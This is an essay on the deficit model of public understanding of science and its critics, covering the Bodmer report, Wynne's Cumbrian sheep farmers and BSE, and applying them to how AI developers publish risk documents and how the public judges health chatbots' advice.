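# The deficit model of public understanding and how AI developers tell the public about risk

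## The deficit model, its critics and the ways AI developers report risk

The deficit model of science communication is the view that people doubt or fear a technology because they lack knowledge, and that experts should supply it. British researchers named the view in the late 1980s in order to attack it. Most of the argument since then has concerned nuclear power, vaccines and genetically modified crops, but it now bears on artificial intelligence too. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish long technical documents about what their models can do and what harm they might cause, and some governments have begun to require such documents by law. A critic of the deficit model would suspect these companies of treating public concern as a lack of knowledge. But the critique may fit them badly, because a company reporting on the dangers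 of its own product, from tests that few outsiders can repeat, is in a very different position from a physicist explaining radiation to a town meeting.

Wang's *Dismantling the deficit model of science communication* describes the classical version of the model as a one-way transfer of facts from experts to laypeople, with the facts presented as free of value judgements. This transfer is supposed to fill gaps in knowledge, change attitudes and behaviour in the desired way, and raise trust in science. A person can accept part of this without the rest. For example, a doctor who explains a dosage can think the patient lacks a fact without thinking that the fact will make the patient trust the drug industry more.

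The usual terms for the alternatives to the deficit model are dialogue and participation. In *Towards an Analytical Framework of Science Communication Models*, Trench uses "dialogue" for exchanges in which scientists also hear from other groups, sometimes only to sharpen their own message, and "participation" for exchanges in which every group can contribute and has a stake in the outcome. Public engagement, in the sense that matters for policy, is a two-way exchange in which members of the public can influence what experts or institutions do, so a consultation that could not have changed any decision does not qualify.

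### From science quizzes to a critique

The idea predates the term "deficit model". The sociologist Brian Wynne, a leading critic of the model, traces its first explicit statements to the 1970s and the growing opposition to nuclear power. Wynne (2006) recounts in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* that scientists of that period began to separate "real" risk from "perceived" risk. They pointed out that routine emissions from a power station endanger health less than driving a car, and concluded that opponents had misunderstood the science.

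Survey researchers were meanwhile trying to measure misunderstanding. The US National Science Foundation began regular surveys in 1979, and in 1983 Jon D. Miller, who worked on them, proposed an influential definition of science literacy. Bauer (2008), in *Survey research and the public understanding of science*, lists its four elements: knowledge of textbook facts, a grasp of methods such as probability and experimental design, an appreciation of how science and technology have benefited society, and the rejection of superstition. Interviewers tested knowledge of facts with short questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms or whether antibiotics kill viruses. They gave a point for each right answer and combined ten or twenty answers into an index.

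The third element of Miller's definition makes approval part of literacy, so the definition can't be used to test cleanly whether literacy produces approval. Someone who knew the facts and the methods but judged that technology had done more harm than good would not meet the definition.

The landmark British report was the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), usually called the Bodmer report after the geneticist Walter Bodmer, who chaired the group that wrote it. The report argued that nearly every public issue has a scientific side, that wider understanding of science would help industry, government and private life, and that scientists have a duty to explain their work. It recommended more science in schools and newspapers, briefings for journalists and communication training for scientists. It also asked the country's social science funding council to sponsor research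 on how to measure public understanding and on its effects.

The model's critics came out of that research, eleven projects that the council funded between 1987 and 1990. Wynne later recalled coining the term "deficit model" in a draft paper for one of the programme's workshops, at Lancaster in May 1988. That August, Millar and Wynne (1988), in *Public understanding of science*, used remarks that non-scientists had made to the media after the Chernobyl accident to argue that people may need to understand how science works and what it can reasonably tell them more than they need to know its contents. Wynne (1991), in *Knowledges in Context*, then turned from what people know to where they go for advice, why, and how they fit it to everyday experience.

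The physicist John Ziman, who had sat on Bodmer's group and later coordinated the research, reached a similar verdict. Ziman (1991), in *Public Understanding of Science*, found the level of public ignorance "very distressing" and wanted every possible means used to reduce it. He also concluded that a simple deficit model could not make sense of many of the programme's results. These views are compatible, though summaries of the critique often miss this. The early critics accepted that everyone, including scientists, has gaps in their knowledge, but, as Wynne insists, they rejected using those gaps to explain why people opposed nuclear power or pesticides.

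### What Bodmer's group believed

In *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, Nerlich (2017) took what she called a quick look at the Bodmer report, which critics often treat as the model's founding text. She could find no real endorsement of the model in it, explicit or implicit. Her best evidence is a sentence in which Bodmer's group expects better understanding to improve public decisions, but "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made". She also noticed that Millar and Wynne, when they set out the view they were attacking, quoted J. H. Fremlin rather than the Bodmer report. Fremlin's 1985 book on power production had blamed public worry about energy on ignorance and an alarmist press.

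Other scholars read the report the opposite way. Bauer writes that the Royal Society "famously assumed" that more knowledge would make attitudes more positive, and according to Wynne, the report rests on the premise that no properly informed person could disagree with whatever science endorsed.

Wynne's reading is hard to reconcile with the text. Bodmer's Royal Society group wrote that wider understanding would not automatically bring consensus. It also asked for research on whether improved understanding has its intended effects at all, which it would have had less reason to do if it had been certain of the answer. But Nerlich was too lenient with the group. In a passage that she added in an epilogue after a reader pointed it out, the group noted that better-informed people gave basic research more support, and took this as a reason to explain basic research to everyone else. Elsewhere the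 group used deficit reasoning to explain a particular fear. It attributed the public's demand for absolute safety in medicines and nuclear power stations largely to a mistaken idea of what science can deliver, reinforced by ignorance of comparative risks. So the group did think that people lacked knowledge and that scientists should supply it, and it sometimes attributed fear to ignorance, but it did not promise that knowledge would bring agreement.

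AI developers deserve the same care. A company that publishes a technical document is supplying information, but anyone who claims it also expects that information to end opposition would have to show this.

### The turn to dialogue, and its limits

British policy changed course in 2000, after the government's handling of mad-cow disease and a bitter dispute over genetically modified food. That February, the science committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, published a report called *Science and Society*. Lord Jenkin of Roding, who had chaired the inquiry, reduced the report to five messages when the Lords debated it a year later (House of Lords, 2001). He said that Britain had a "crisis of trust" in scientists' pronouncements, alongside a strong interest in popular science, and that science raised questions of value as well as fact. He also said that one-way "public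 understanding of science" should give way to dialogue, that regulators in particular should be open by default, and that scientists should put up with a free press.

The government accepted all five points and almost all of the committee's 26 detailed recommendations, but refused separate funding to reward scientists for communicating. Wynne, the critique's leading author, had been one of the committee's two specialist advisers, so the critique reached official policy partly through him. In October 2000, the science minister and the director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, wrote in their foreword to *Science and the Public*, which the Trust produced with the Office of Science and Technology, that most people agreed the deficit model was "less relevant today".

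Practice changed less than the vocabulary did. Trench doubts that scientists changed their approach so quickly, and thinks the familiar story of progress from deficit to dialogue is more a recommendation than a description. One of his examples is a 1994 national consensus conference on plant biotechnology. A British research council sponsored it but, according to the account he cites, saw no need to develop it further. Wang cites a 2014 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in which 84% called the public's lack of scientific knowledge a major problem for science. The survey shows how natural this diagnosis still feels to scientists, though, as Ziman's case shows, a scientist can share it without believing in the deficit model.

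Wynne went further and argued that institutions kept abandoning the deficit model and then reinventing it. He pointed to the British government's 2004 science strategy, which planned early public debate out of a stated concern that scepticism might hold new technologies back. He also listed newer deficits that officials and scientists had ascribed to the public: a failure to understand that science cannot offer certainty, ignorance of a technology's benefits, and a lack of trust.

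The last of these, the trust deficit, matters most for AI. This diagnosis holds that the public lacks trust rather than facts, and Wynne includes transparency among the cures that institutions prescribe for it. An organisation can therefore make its files public and still be following the deficit model, if its aim is to be believed. Publishing evidence so that outsiders can reach another conclusion serves a different purpose, even when the document looks the same.

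### Four claims inside the critique

The critique of the deficit model contains at least four logically independent claims, though critics tend to present them as one.

Claim 1 is that more knowledge does not reliably bring more support. Surveys and experiments can test this claim about cause and effect. The British survey that Ziman reported, for instance, linked greater understanding with more support for building powerful computers but more opposition to research on human embryos. Because the claim is about what happens reliably, one topic on which facts win people over would not refute it, but a steady pattern across many topics would. Knowledge may still help people decide better without making them more favourable, so the claim does not imply that knowledge is useless. The claim needs some adjustment for AI. The nuclear scientists in Wynne's account wanted to calm people down, whereas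 an AI developer that writes about catastrophic risk is at least partly raising an alarm, and it is not obvious which change in public opinion the company would count as success.

Claim 2, which could be called the epistemic-asymmetry critique, is that experts are not the only people with knowledge. Ziman observed that people rely on uncodified but "highly expert" knowledge from their working lives, and that survey respondents who struggled with direct questions about scientific inquiry followed the logic of a drug trial very well. The standard example is from after Chernobyl, when government scientists neglected what Cumbrian sheep farmers knew about their own hills. Relevant knowledge that people without formal credentials gain from work or experience is usually called lay expertise. The second half of the claim is that experts know less than they let on, or that their knowledge covers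 a narrower field than they suggest. Wang makes this point using the ideas of Ludwik Fleck, a physician and philosopher of the 1930s, who saw specialists as laypeople on nearly every subject but their own. The strength of claim 2 depends on the question, since a farmer cannot work out how fast radioactive caesium decays from knowing about grazing.

Claim 3 is that people judge the institution as well as the message. Ziman reported that a source's credibility depends strongly on the interests people think it has. Wynne wrote in an earlier paper that trust and credibility describe the relationship between the parties, not the information that passes between them. If so, people can be right to believe a statement about a risk from one speaker and doubt the same statement from another, and their distrust may be an accurate judgment of the speaker. The trust-deficit diagnosis leaves out that possibility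 because it treats distrust as something missing in the listener. The Royal Society's 2026 report revisiting Bodmer's themes put British trust in university scientists at 87%, and lower for scientists in industry, which includes frontier AI developers.

Claim 4 is that experts define the question too narrowly. Wynne argues that scientists in the nuclear controversy took "risk" to mean deaths from the radiation that power stations routinely discharge, which left out long-lived waste, uranium mining, weapons, civil liberties and the question of how many more stations would follow. The Lords committee similarly warned that people may object to the reduction of an issue to science, and that officials then mistake this for hostility to science itself. In the fieldwork that Wynne cites, people wanted institutions to admit that surprises would come, to have an accountable plan for them, and to open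 the purposes behind an innovation to debate. They typically did not ask for the innovation to stop. Evidence can show that a definition left something out, but a survey can't settle whether the omission was wrong, because that depends partly on who has the right to set the question.

An AI example shows that some of these claims can apply where another barely does. Suppose a developer reports that its model gives a novice no useful help in making a dangerous virus. Most members of the public know little that bears on this, so claim 2 applies only weakly. They still have good reason to discount a company's assurance about its own product, as one would expect from claim 3. Even a fully credible report would not settle whether anyone should be building such models, and for whose benefit, which are the questions claim 4 is about.

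Wynne might well object to separating his critique into parts, because he attributes all these failures to scientific institutions' habitual refusal to count their own conduct among the causes of mistrust. But a single explanation is hard to apply to a new industry, which may show some of the failures but not others.

The virus example is an inference from the critique, not one of its findings, and the same is true of most applications to AI risk. Writers on science communication have so far been more interested in AI as a tool that people must learn to use than as a source of risk. Hudson and Franklin (2023), in *Science Communications for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that efforts to improve the public's AI literacy have followed the deficit model. They also argue that numerical explanations of an AI system's decisions can overload lay users, while a plain written list of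 factors raises both understanding and trust. Their advice is meant for explaining a product to its users. A citizen weighing a company's account of a danger has different needs, and an explanation that raises that citizen's trust is an improvement only if the company deserves that trust.

### What AI developers publish

Frontier developers report on risk in four main kinds of document.

| Document | When it appears | What the developer puts in it |
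|---|---|---|
| System card | With the release of a model | Results of tests, known faults and the safeguards in place |
| Safety framework | As a standing policy, with revisions | Dangerous capabilities to watch for, the thresholds that count as serious, and the safeguards the company promises once a model reaches one |
| Risk report | At intervals | An argument about how much catastrophic risk the company's models pose, with the evidence for it |
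| Incident report | After something has gone wrong | What happened, what harm followed and what the company changed |

System cards are the most familiar way AI developers report risk. They describe an AI system, and some run past a hundred pages. A risk report has to justify a conclusion, so readers can check whether the evidence supports it as well as whether the facts are right. A safety framework is closer to a promise, and outsiders can compare the developer's later conduct with it. Incident reports may go to a regulator without reaching the public.

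In each case the company is writing about its own product, and it also decides what to redact, or remove before publication. Some redactions protect the public, for example by withholding details that would help someone build a weapon. Others protect trade secrets, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell the two kinds apart.

Third-party evaluators offer a partial check by testing models or reviewing a developer's claims, often with private access to unreleased models or internal documents. They include METR, a non-profit organisation in California, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. An evaluator can run its own tests and disagree in public. But if it has no legal power to demand access, it depends on the developer's consent, and the terms of access may limit what it can publish.

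Few citizens will ever read a system card. Whatever they learn of its contents comes through the regulators, researchers, journalists and campaign groups that read technical disclosures on their behalf. The classical deficit model leaves out these intermediaries and has only an expert who speaks and a public that listens. A document that is useless for educating the public directly may still be very useful to an intermediary who can analyse it.

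There are three competing positions on what developers and regulators should do. Some people want to teach the public, arguing that citizens cannot judge AI risk without knowing what the systems can do. Others want developers to learn from the public, who have experience of AI and views about its purposes that the companies lack. A third group wants evidence transparency, which means that developers publish the evidence behind a risk judgement so that outsiders can reach their own. The three groups disagree about whether more information changes what people think about AI; how much of the relevant knowledge developers have, how much users have and how much nobody has; whether the public is uninformed because developers withhold evidence; and whether people can believe a developer's account of its own risks. Claim 1 bears directly on the first of these disputes, Claim 2 on the second and Claim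 3 on the fourth. The older critique of the deficit model contains little about withheld evidence and deals mainly with knowledge that scientists were eager to share.

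## The case for teaching the public about AI risk

Steve Miller (not Jon D. Miller, who defined science literacy), who worked on planetary science and science communication at University College London, defended teaching in 2001, when the deficit model was already out of favour. He accepted much of the critique, including the value of local knowledge, but pointed out that scientists still knew more than the public after scholars had given up the model. He argued that governments and companies pay researchers large sums to find things out, and that something would be "very wrong" if those researchers knew no more about their subjects than everyone else. He did not want scientists' greater knowledge to become a taboo subject. The same argument applies to AI, since a developer's staff have run tests that no user could repeat at home.

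Miller thought that factual communication probably had little lasting effect on how much people know, because they learn what a task requires, use it and then forget it. A traveller who needs safe water will want to know that boiling kills viruses and antibiotics don't, but may still get the survey question about electrons and atoms wrong. If Miller was right, a good lesson about AI risk gives people a fact they can use when they have a decision to make, and a general course that ends in a quiz is a poor substitute.

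Members of the public sometimes complain about the knowledge gap themselves. *Use of the deficit model in a shared culture of argumentation*, an unfinished paper by Wright and Nerlich, analyses a discussion among six people in the Cornish town of Bude in June 2001, when foot-and-mouth disease had just reached the area and the government was slaughtering livestock to stop it. One participant said that people did not know enough of the science to judge the situation, so the media judged it for them. Another replied that nobody needed the science and people only had to "be informed", and a third compared scientists to paramedics, whom bystanders leave to get on with the job. The group had also heard that the virus could travel up to five hundred miles through the air, and wondered why, if so, the authorities treated a road as enough of a break between farms. An expert could probably have explained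 this in a few sentences.

Wright and Nerlich conclude that lay people have their own version of the deficit model and want scientists to communicate better. The transcript supports the first conclusion better than the second. When the moderator asked what information they wanted, the participants answered "the truth" and "consistency", and they blamed the agriculture ministry and the media more than the scientists. Six people in one town cannot represent the British public, but they do show that lay people too can want experts to fill a gap in public knowledge.

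### How AI experts describe the gap

Some AI experts reason about their own field in much the same way. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Hardly anyone had expected a pause, but many had wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Most interviewees saw a large gap between what AI was like and what the public understood.

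Chuck Anderson, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, said that poorly reviewed publications and the popular press had led people to misunderstand what AI could do and to neglect its potential harm. James Koppel, a software researcher who worried about human extinction, would have done a lot to "convince one person to take AI risks more seriously". Unlike the nuclear scientists of the 1970s, these signatories expected knowledge to make people worry more, but they too assumed that facts would move opinion towards their view. Anderson, however, blamed researchers and journalists, not their readers.

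The interviewees were also frank about what they did not know. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at MIT, said of the leading models that "we have often no idea what they're doing". So part of what these experts had to teach in 2023 was that nobody fully understood the technology. All of them had signed the letter, and colleagues who refused to sign may have seen the public differently.

Hudson and Franklin criticised AI literacy efforts for following the deficit model, but they did not reject the model entirely. They still thought it important to explain how a technology works and what it may do to society, as long as the teacher listens to the response and adjusts the message. When an explanation fails, they advise finding out whether the audience lacks knowledge or the explanation was bad. They also cite a 2019 survey of 2,000 American adults, in which most people used AI but claimed that they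 didn't. This is a clear gap in knowledge, and it leaves people badly placed to judge what could go wrong with AI.

The appeal of the deficit model may have other sources besides its merits. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, give four reasons why it persists:

- Scientists learn in their training to follow the evidence, and they expect the public to process information in the same way.
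- Few science degrees teach communication, or the research on how people form opinions.
- Many scientists think of the public as a separate group from themselves, and some think of it as an ignorant one.
- The model suits policymakers, because schools can treat ignorance and politicians of both main US parties can support education, while distrust and clashing values have no such simple remedy.

The evidence for these reasons is thin. Simis and colleagues surveyed 254 academics at one American university, about a fifth of those they approached. Respondents with a better opinion of social science put less weight on knowledge as a source of public attitudes. But the team asked only about nanotechnology, and opinion of social science accounted for 1.4% of the variation in the answers. Three quarters of the descriptions of "the public" treated it as a group of other people, and 18% were negative.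 The team found no statistically significant link between these descriptions and belief in the deficit model.

Even if all four reasons are correct, they explain why people hold a belief without showing whether it is true. Simis and colleagues accept that knowledge can increase support for a technology, though they think trust and existing values often matter more. Their point about policy probably also applies to AI, which they did not study. A government that pays for AI literacy classes can look active without deciding what companies may build.

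### The mental-models method

Anyone who wants to teach the public therefore needs a way to find the gaps in public knowledge that matter without relying on experts' instincts. Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, describe such a method, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed about thirty years earlier. A mental model here is a person's working picture of how something happens, not an AI model. Morgan and Fischhoff reject the deficit model and say that scientists have failed to understand the public. But their method still ends with experts supplying knowledge that people lack, and it offers the most careful version of the case for teaching.

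The method has five steps:

1. The team finds out what science bears on a particular decision. It asks members of the audience about their goals and options, asks scientists what they know that is relevant, and repeats this as needed.
2. It sets out the science in an influence diagram, which serves as the experts' mental model. Each factor is a node, and an arrow joins two factors if knowing one should change a prediction about the other. An arrow would run from a person's age to the risk of severe COVID-19, for example.
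3. It interviews members of the audience, using open questions based on the diagram, to learn what they believe and how they put it in their own words.
4. It compares the two mental models. If people mention something that the experts overlooked, the team adds it to the diagram and, where necessary, brings in another expert. If people lack a relevant fact or have it wrong, the team plans material that connects the science to what they already think.
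5. It writes the text and tests it. People from the audience read a draft and say whatever comes into their heads, and the team revises the draft and tests it again.

The interviews tend to produce surprises. In a study of radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, people wrongly assumed that it was a long-lasting contaminant like the chemicals at a toxic waste site. Householders can readily fix the problem, but someone who thinks a house is permanently contaminated may see little point in testing it. Learning that the problem can be fixed could change what they do, whereas a lecture on radioactive decay probably would not. In Kenya, experts wanted farmers to dip poultry carcasses in a disinfectant that could reduce foodborne illness, but did not know that shoppers avoided disinfected carcasses for fear of the chemicals.

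Morgan and Fischhoff mention dozens of other applications, from vaccines to storm surges, but give no figures on whether people who read the resulting texts made better decisions. Answering that question requires experiments on how information affects people's views and behaviour.

### A worked example: a wrong answer about health

As an illustration, drawn from studies that had other purposes, suppose a public health agency wants to help people who ask a chatbot about a symptom and may get a wrong answer. A wrong answer can do serious harm. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old man who had studied nutrition at college, wanted to avoid chloride and read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months and spent three weeks in hospital, hallucinating and convinced that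 his neighbour was poisoning him. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, none made the same mistake, and he now worries more about what their answers leave out.

People must decide whether to act on the answer, check it or see a doctor, and how soon. The agency would ask them about their real options, including what a visit costs and how long the wait would be. It would then consult doctors, AI engineers and researchers who study how people use chatbots.

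At the centre of the diagram is the chance that an exchange with a chatbot ends in harm. This is the product of three chances: that the answer is wrong or leaves out something vital, that the person acts on such an answer, and that acting on it causes damage. How much damage a mistake does depends on the illness and how fast it gets worse. Whether the answer is right depends partly on what the person typed and partly on the chatbot's sources. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, and that the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. Telling people to check the source is therefore poor advice unless they also learn to check what the source sells.

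For the interviews, the agency could build on *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 people thought aloud while they questioned a chatbot about fictional health problems. Nine had trouble knowing how to begin or what details to give. Five first tested the chatbot with general questions, such as "what are migraines?", to see whether the answers matched what they already knew. Six checked whether the reply restated their question correctly, and took a correct restatement as a sign that the rest would be sound. One participant said of the chatbot's tone, "It sounds so sure, but I don't know if it's right".

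A general warning that chatbots can be wrong would add little. *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis* reports that about 82% of survey participants already knew that ChatGPT's health advice may not be accurate. People lack a way to tell which answers to doubt. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, but only about 10% thought that chatbots gave them enough to judge an answer's trustworthiness "to a very great extent".

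A confident tone is also a poor guide to which wrong answers will mislead people. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot answers, five of which were wrong. Depending on the answer, 11% to 36% of participants judged a wrong answer accurate. The one that misled the most people was tentative, suggesting that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The answers differed in too many ways to show what caused this, and the researchers, not clinicians, decided which answers were wrong. Still, the result gives an agency planning a leaflet about overconfident chatbots reason to reconsider.

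The results of the comparison might look like this:

| What users believe or do | What the experts' diagram adds | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| They know that chatbots make mistakes | Nothing that would change the decision | Little or nothing |
| They try out the chatbot with an easy question | A right answer to a common question says little about an unusual case | A correct test answer does not vouch for the next one |
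| They feel reassured when the reply repeats their details | A chatbot can restate the question correctly and still get the cause wrong | Judge the advice separately from the summary |
| They listen for a confident tone | Cautious wording can also carry a wrong answer | Ask what would happen if the answer were wrong |

Users could also improve the experts' diagram. In the study by Ramesh and colleagues, four of the five participants over 65 decided what to tell the chatbot by recalling what doctors usually ask, such as when a symptom began and how bad it is. An engineer might not have thought of this approach, and the agency could pass it on.

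A first draft of the text might read: "A chatbot can repeat your symptoms correctly and still be wrong about the cause. If a mistake could be dangerous, speak to a doctor or pharmacist before you act." The agency would then watch people read it. If they took "dangerous" to mean only heart attacks, the agency would have to name other cases. Adding a standard disclaimer to the chatbot's answers would be easier, but Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. What people say they would do is also weak evidence of what they will do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found that research on whether people follow chatbots' diagnostic advice relies largely on stated intentions, so the agency should also find out what its readers did.

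### Who teaches, and what

This case assumes that people have reason to trust the teacher and that experts agree on the lesson. A health agency explaining chatbot mistakes comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because doctors can usually say which answers were wrong. But when a company explains whether its next model could escape human control, the science is unsettled, the company has a stake in the answer, and listeners have no personal choice to make that resembles calling a doctor. When one participant in Bude asked for the truth, another told him, "You can forget that one". Miller himself noted that the science people meet in threatening situations is often still being worked out.

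The best reply is that a regulator or a university could use the mental-models method instead of the developer, and that the material can cover unsettled questions. Morgan and Fischhoff want public agencies to have their own risk-communication departments, though their main example is discouraging. The US Food and Drug Administration began building one in 2003, but it later lost its social science support staff, and when they wrote, its advisory committee had not met since 2018. Where experts disagree, the team can mark those points on the diagram, explain the disagreement in the text, and revise both as evidence comes in. The audience can also correct the experts during the interviews, as the Kenyan shoppers did.

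Morgan and Fischhoff add that risk communication aims to inform decisions, not to manipulate them. That is only a stated intention, and a company that learned from interviews what frightens people could use the knowledge to reassure them rather than inform them. A sponsor can make the intention easier to check by publishing the diagram, the interview questions and the test results, and by committing in advance to count it as a success when a reader understands the text and still rejects the technology.

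## The case for learning from the public

The mental-models method lets the public correct the experts, but the experts still choose the subject and write the lesson. People who want developers to learn from the public think this leaves the experts with too much control. They argue that outsiders often know things the experts need to know, and that citizens should help define the question. Their best-known evidence comes from Cumbria, in north-west England. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) describes how sheep farmers there had to deal with government scientists after the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

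### A three-week forecast

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986. According to *The Golem at Large*, the radioactive cloud travelled 4,000 kilometres with almost no rain before thunderstorms brought some of it down on the British uplands. Scientists and ministers said at first that the effects would be negligible, but on 20 June the agriculture minister banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria, because of radioactive caesium in the lambs. Scientists expected the levels to fall below the legal limit in about three weeks. Hill farmers could cope with a ban that short because they sell few lambs before late August.

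After the three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely. Griffiths (2012), then the Welsh health minister, said that 9,800 UK holdings, with more than four million sheep, were originally under restriction. The last controls, on eight farms in Cumbria and 327 in Wales, ended 26 years after the accident, according to the BBC's *Post-Chernobyl disaster sheep controls lifted on last UK farms*.

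The forecast failed because the scientists based their model on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically so that plants can't take it up. On such land, lambs eat contaminated grass once and the problem then fades. But the Cumbrian fells are acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so roots draw it back into the grass and the sheep eat it again. Researchers had studied how upland peat erodes and how deep substances sink into it, but not how it affects the chemistry of caesium. The scientists took about two years to work out what had gone wrong.

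Meanwhile the hill farmers lost money. The government let them sell contaminated lambs if the animals were marked. Buyers could move marked lambs but could not slaughter them until their caesium levels had fallen. Prices for marked lambs collapsed, and many lowland farmers bought them, waited and sold them at a large profit. Scientists advised the hill farmers to keep their sheep, but those who did missed the period in which they had to sell to qualify for compensation.

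Some of the scientists' advice was wrong in ways that hill farmers could have pointed out. They suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but valley grass is so scarce that it would be "reduced to a desert in days", as one farmer put it, which would also harm the next year's breeding. An official mentioned straw as feed, but another farmer said no sheep would even look at it. In a trial of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, researchers fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. Wynne writes that the researchers ignored this and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given. One of his notes is less conclusive, reporting that the researchers' published paper recorded the weight loss but suggested that the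 bentonite might have caused it.

The farmers could not have worked out how caesium behaves in peat from what they knew about grazing and fences. Other scientists were best placed to correct the forecast. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known the contamination would last and had said so at the time, but that an official advisory system dominated by physicists' ways of thinking had ignored them. So the case supports listening to neglected specialists as much as listening to farmers.

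### Why the farmers suspected Sellafield

Many farmers doubted that the caesium came from Chernobyl. Within three months the restricted area in Cumbria had shrunk from about 500 farms to a crescent of 150, very close to Sellafield, the nuclear complex formerly called Windscale. A reactor there had caught fire in 1957 and spread radioactive iodine and caesium over much the same hills. The fuller extent of the cover-up became public only after 1987. In the 1980s an official inquiry confirmed an excess of childhood leukaemia near the plant but did not establish the cause. The operators turned out to have misled that inquiry about past discharges, perhaps inadvertently. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they disbelieved the scientists about 1986, many talked about the 1957 fire, and the interviewers took a while to realise that the farmers were answering the question.

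The scientists had a good argument that the caesium came from Chernobyl. Caesium-137 takes about thirty years to lose half its radioactivity and caesium-134 takes about two, so the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 rises as fallout ages. Fresh material from Chernobyl had a ratio of about two to one, and older material from Sellafield about ten to one. Scientists likened the ratio to a fingerprint and told public meetings that it ruled out Sellafield as the source. Officials later attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl and the rest to other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

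The farmers who said that none of the caesium came from Russia were therefore wrong, as were the scientists who said that none came from Sellafield. Wynne's evidence does not show how much of the older caesium came from the 1957 fire, whether routine discharges had contaminated the high fells, or whether anyone had hidden measurements. When the farmers asked the agriculture ministry for readings from the fells before 1986, it referred them first to a document with only later data, and then to earlier figures from the coastal lowlands. Perhaps nobody had taken readings on the fells before 1986, though the authorities had had good reason to since the fire.

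### What one case can show

Wynne concluded that people judge scientific advice through their relationship with those who give it, and that this relationship is tied to their sense of who they are. When scientists ignored what the farmers knew, the farmers felt that the scientists were denying their identity as specialists. One complained that officials think "a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe". But the farmers also had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield and needed to believe that it was safe, so they seldom voiced their suspicions in public. An attitude survey might have recorded them as "don't knows". Wynne argues that officials who mistake such silence for trust will see later anger as a sudden and irrational change of mind. The farmers' distrust was selective. Ecologists at a research station in the south of the county soon had a reputation among them for admitting uncertainty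 and listening.

In his Times Higher Education review *Woolly thinking in the field* (1996), Lewis Wolpert, a biologist at University College London, criticized a book that Wynne had co-edited. He asked whether the sheep dispute was much more than "a typical local authority conflict" and why there were no interviews with scientists. He thought it hardly surprising that local people distrusted experts. He also accused the book's contributors of assuming that the public's reconstructions of science were as valid as science itself.

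Wolpert's complaint about interviews does not apply to the 1992 paper. Wynne's team conducted more than fifty interviews for it, each lasting one to two hours, with farmers, scientists and ministry officials. But Wynne quotes the farmers at length and the scientists hardly at all, and he leaves open what doubts the scientists had in private. This is weak evidence for his claim that the farmers were more willing than the scientists to reflect on the limits of what they knew.

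The charge that the study shows little is harder to answer. The farmers had heard two confident forecasts that turned out to be wrong, and they often gave this as their reason for no longer believing the experts. Their distrust can be explained this way without a theory of identity, and one case with no comparison group can't show how much identity added to it. The case does show that distrust can be a reasonable inference from an institution's record, so distrust of experts doesn't have to come from ignorance.

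Wynne has said that people misread him as claiming that lay opinion is as valid as science. At a talk in Dublin in 2011, he explained that he had never meant to give non-experts' opinions equal value on a technical point (Murphy, 2017, *Little Country, Big Talk*). In 2002, Harry Collins and Robert Evans had asked where lay expertise stops.

### Reassurance over BSE

Unlike the Cumbrian forecasters, who were too sure of a mistaken model, British officials dealing with BSE, or mad-cow disease, knew they were uncertain. BSE is a fatal brain disease of cattle, and the government introduced precautions in case people could catch it from beef. But according to the official inquiry's findings, reproduced in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, the government did not tell the public about that possibility, or even the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions. Those people might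 have taken more care had they known that human health could be at risk.

The BSE inquiry found that the government had not lied. The government believed the risk was remote and was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003) notes that the inquiry criticised two successive Chief Medical Officers for giving the impression that eating beef carried no risk. In the BBC's *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000), the former health secretary Stephen Dorrell said he had been mistaken to claim there was "no conceivable risk from beef". People felt betrayed when the government announced in March 1996 that BSE had probably spread to humans. The Independent reported that the inquiry advised expert committees not to water down their assessments for fear of causing alarm.

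A common defence of reassurance is that the public can't handle uncertainty. Robert May, a chief scientific adviser to the government, wrote that people had come to expect a life free of risk and could mistake honest debate among scientists for weakness. Wynne calls this view largely "evidence-free". He adds that people who demand zero risk may mean that they don't trust the institution enough to allow it any discretion. A farmers' union representative in Cumbria had made a similar point when he said that a scientist who admits he doesn't know gives some hope for the future.

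### Institutions that look everywhere but at themselves

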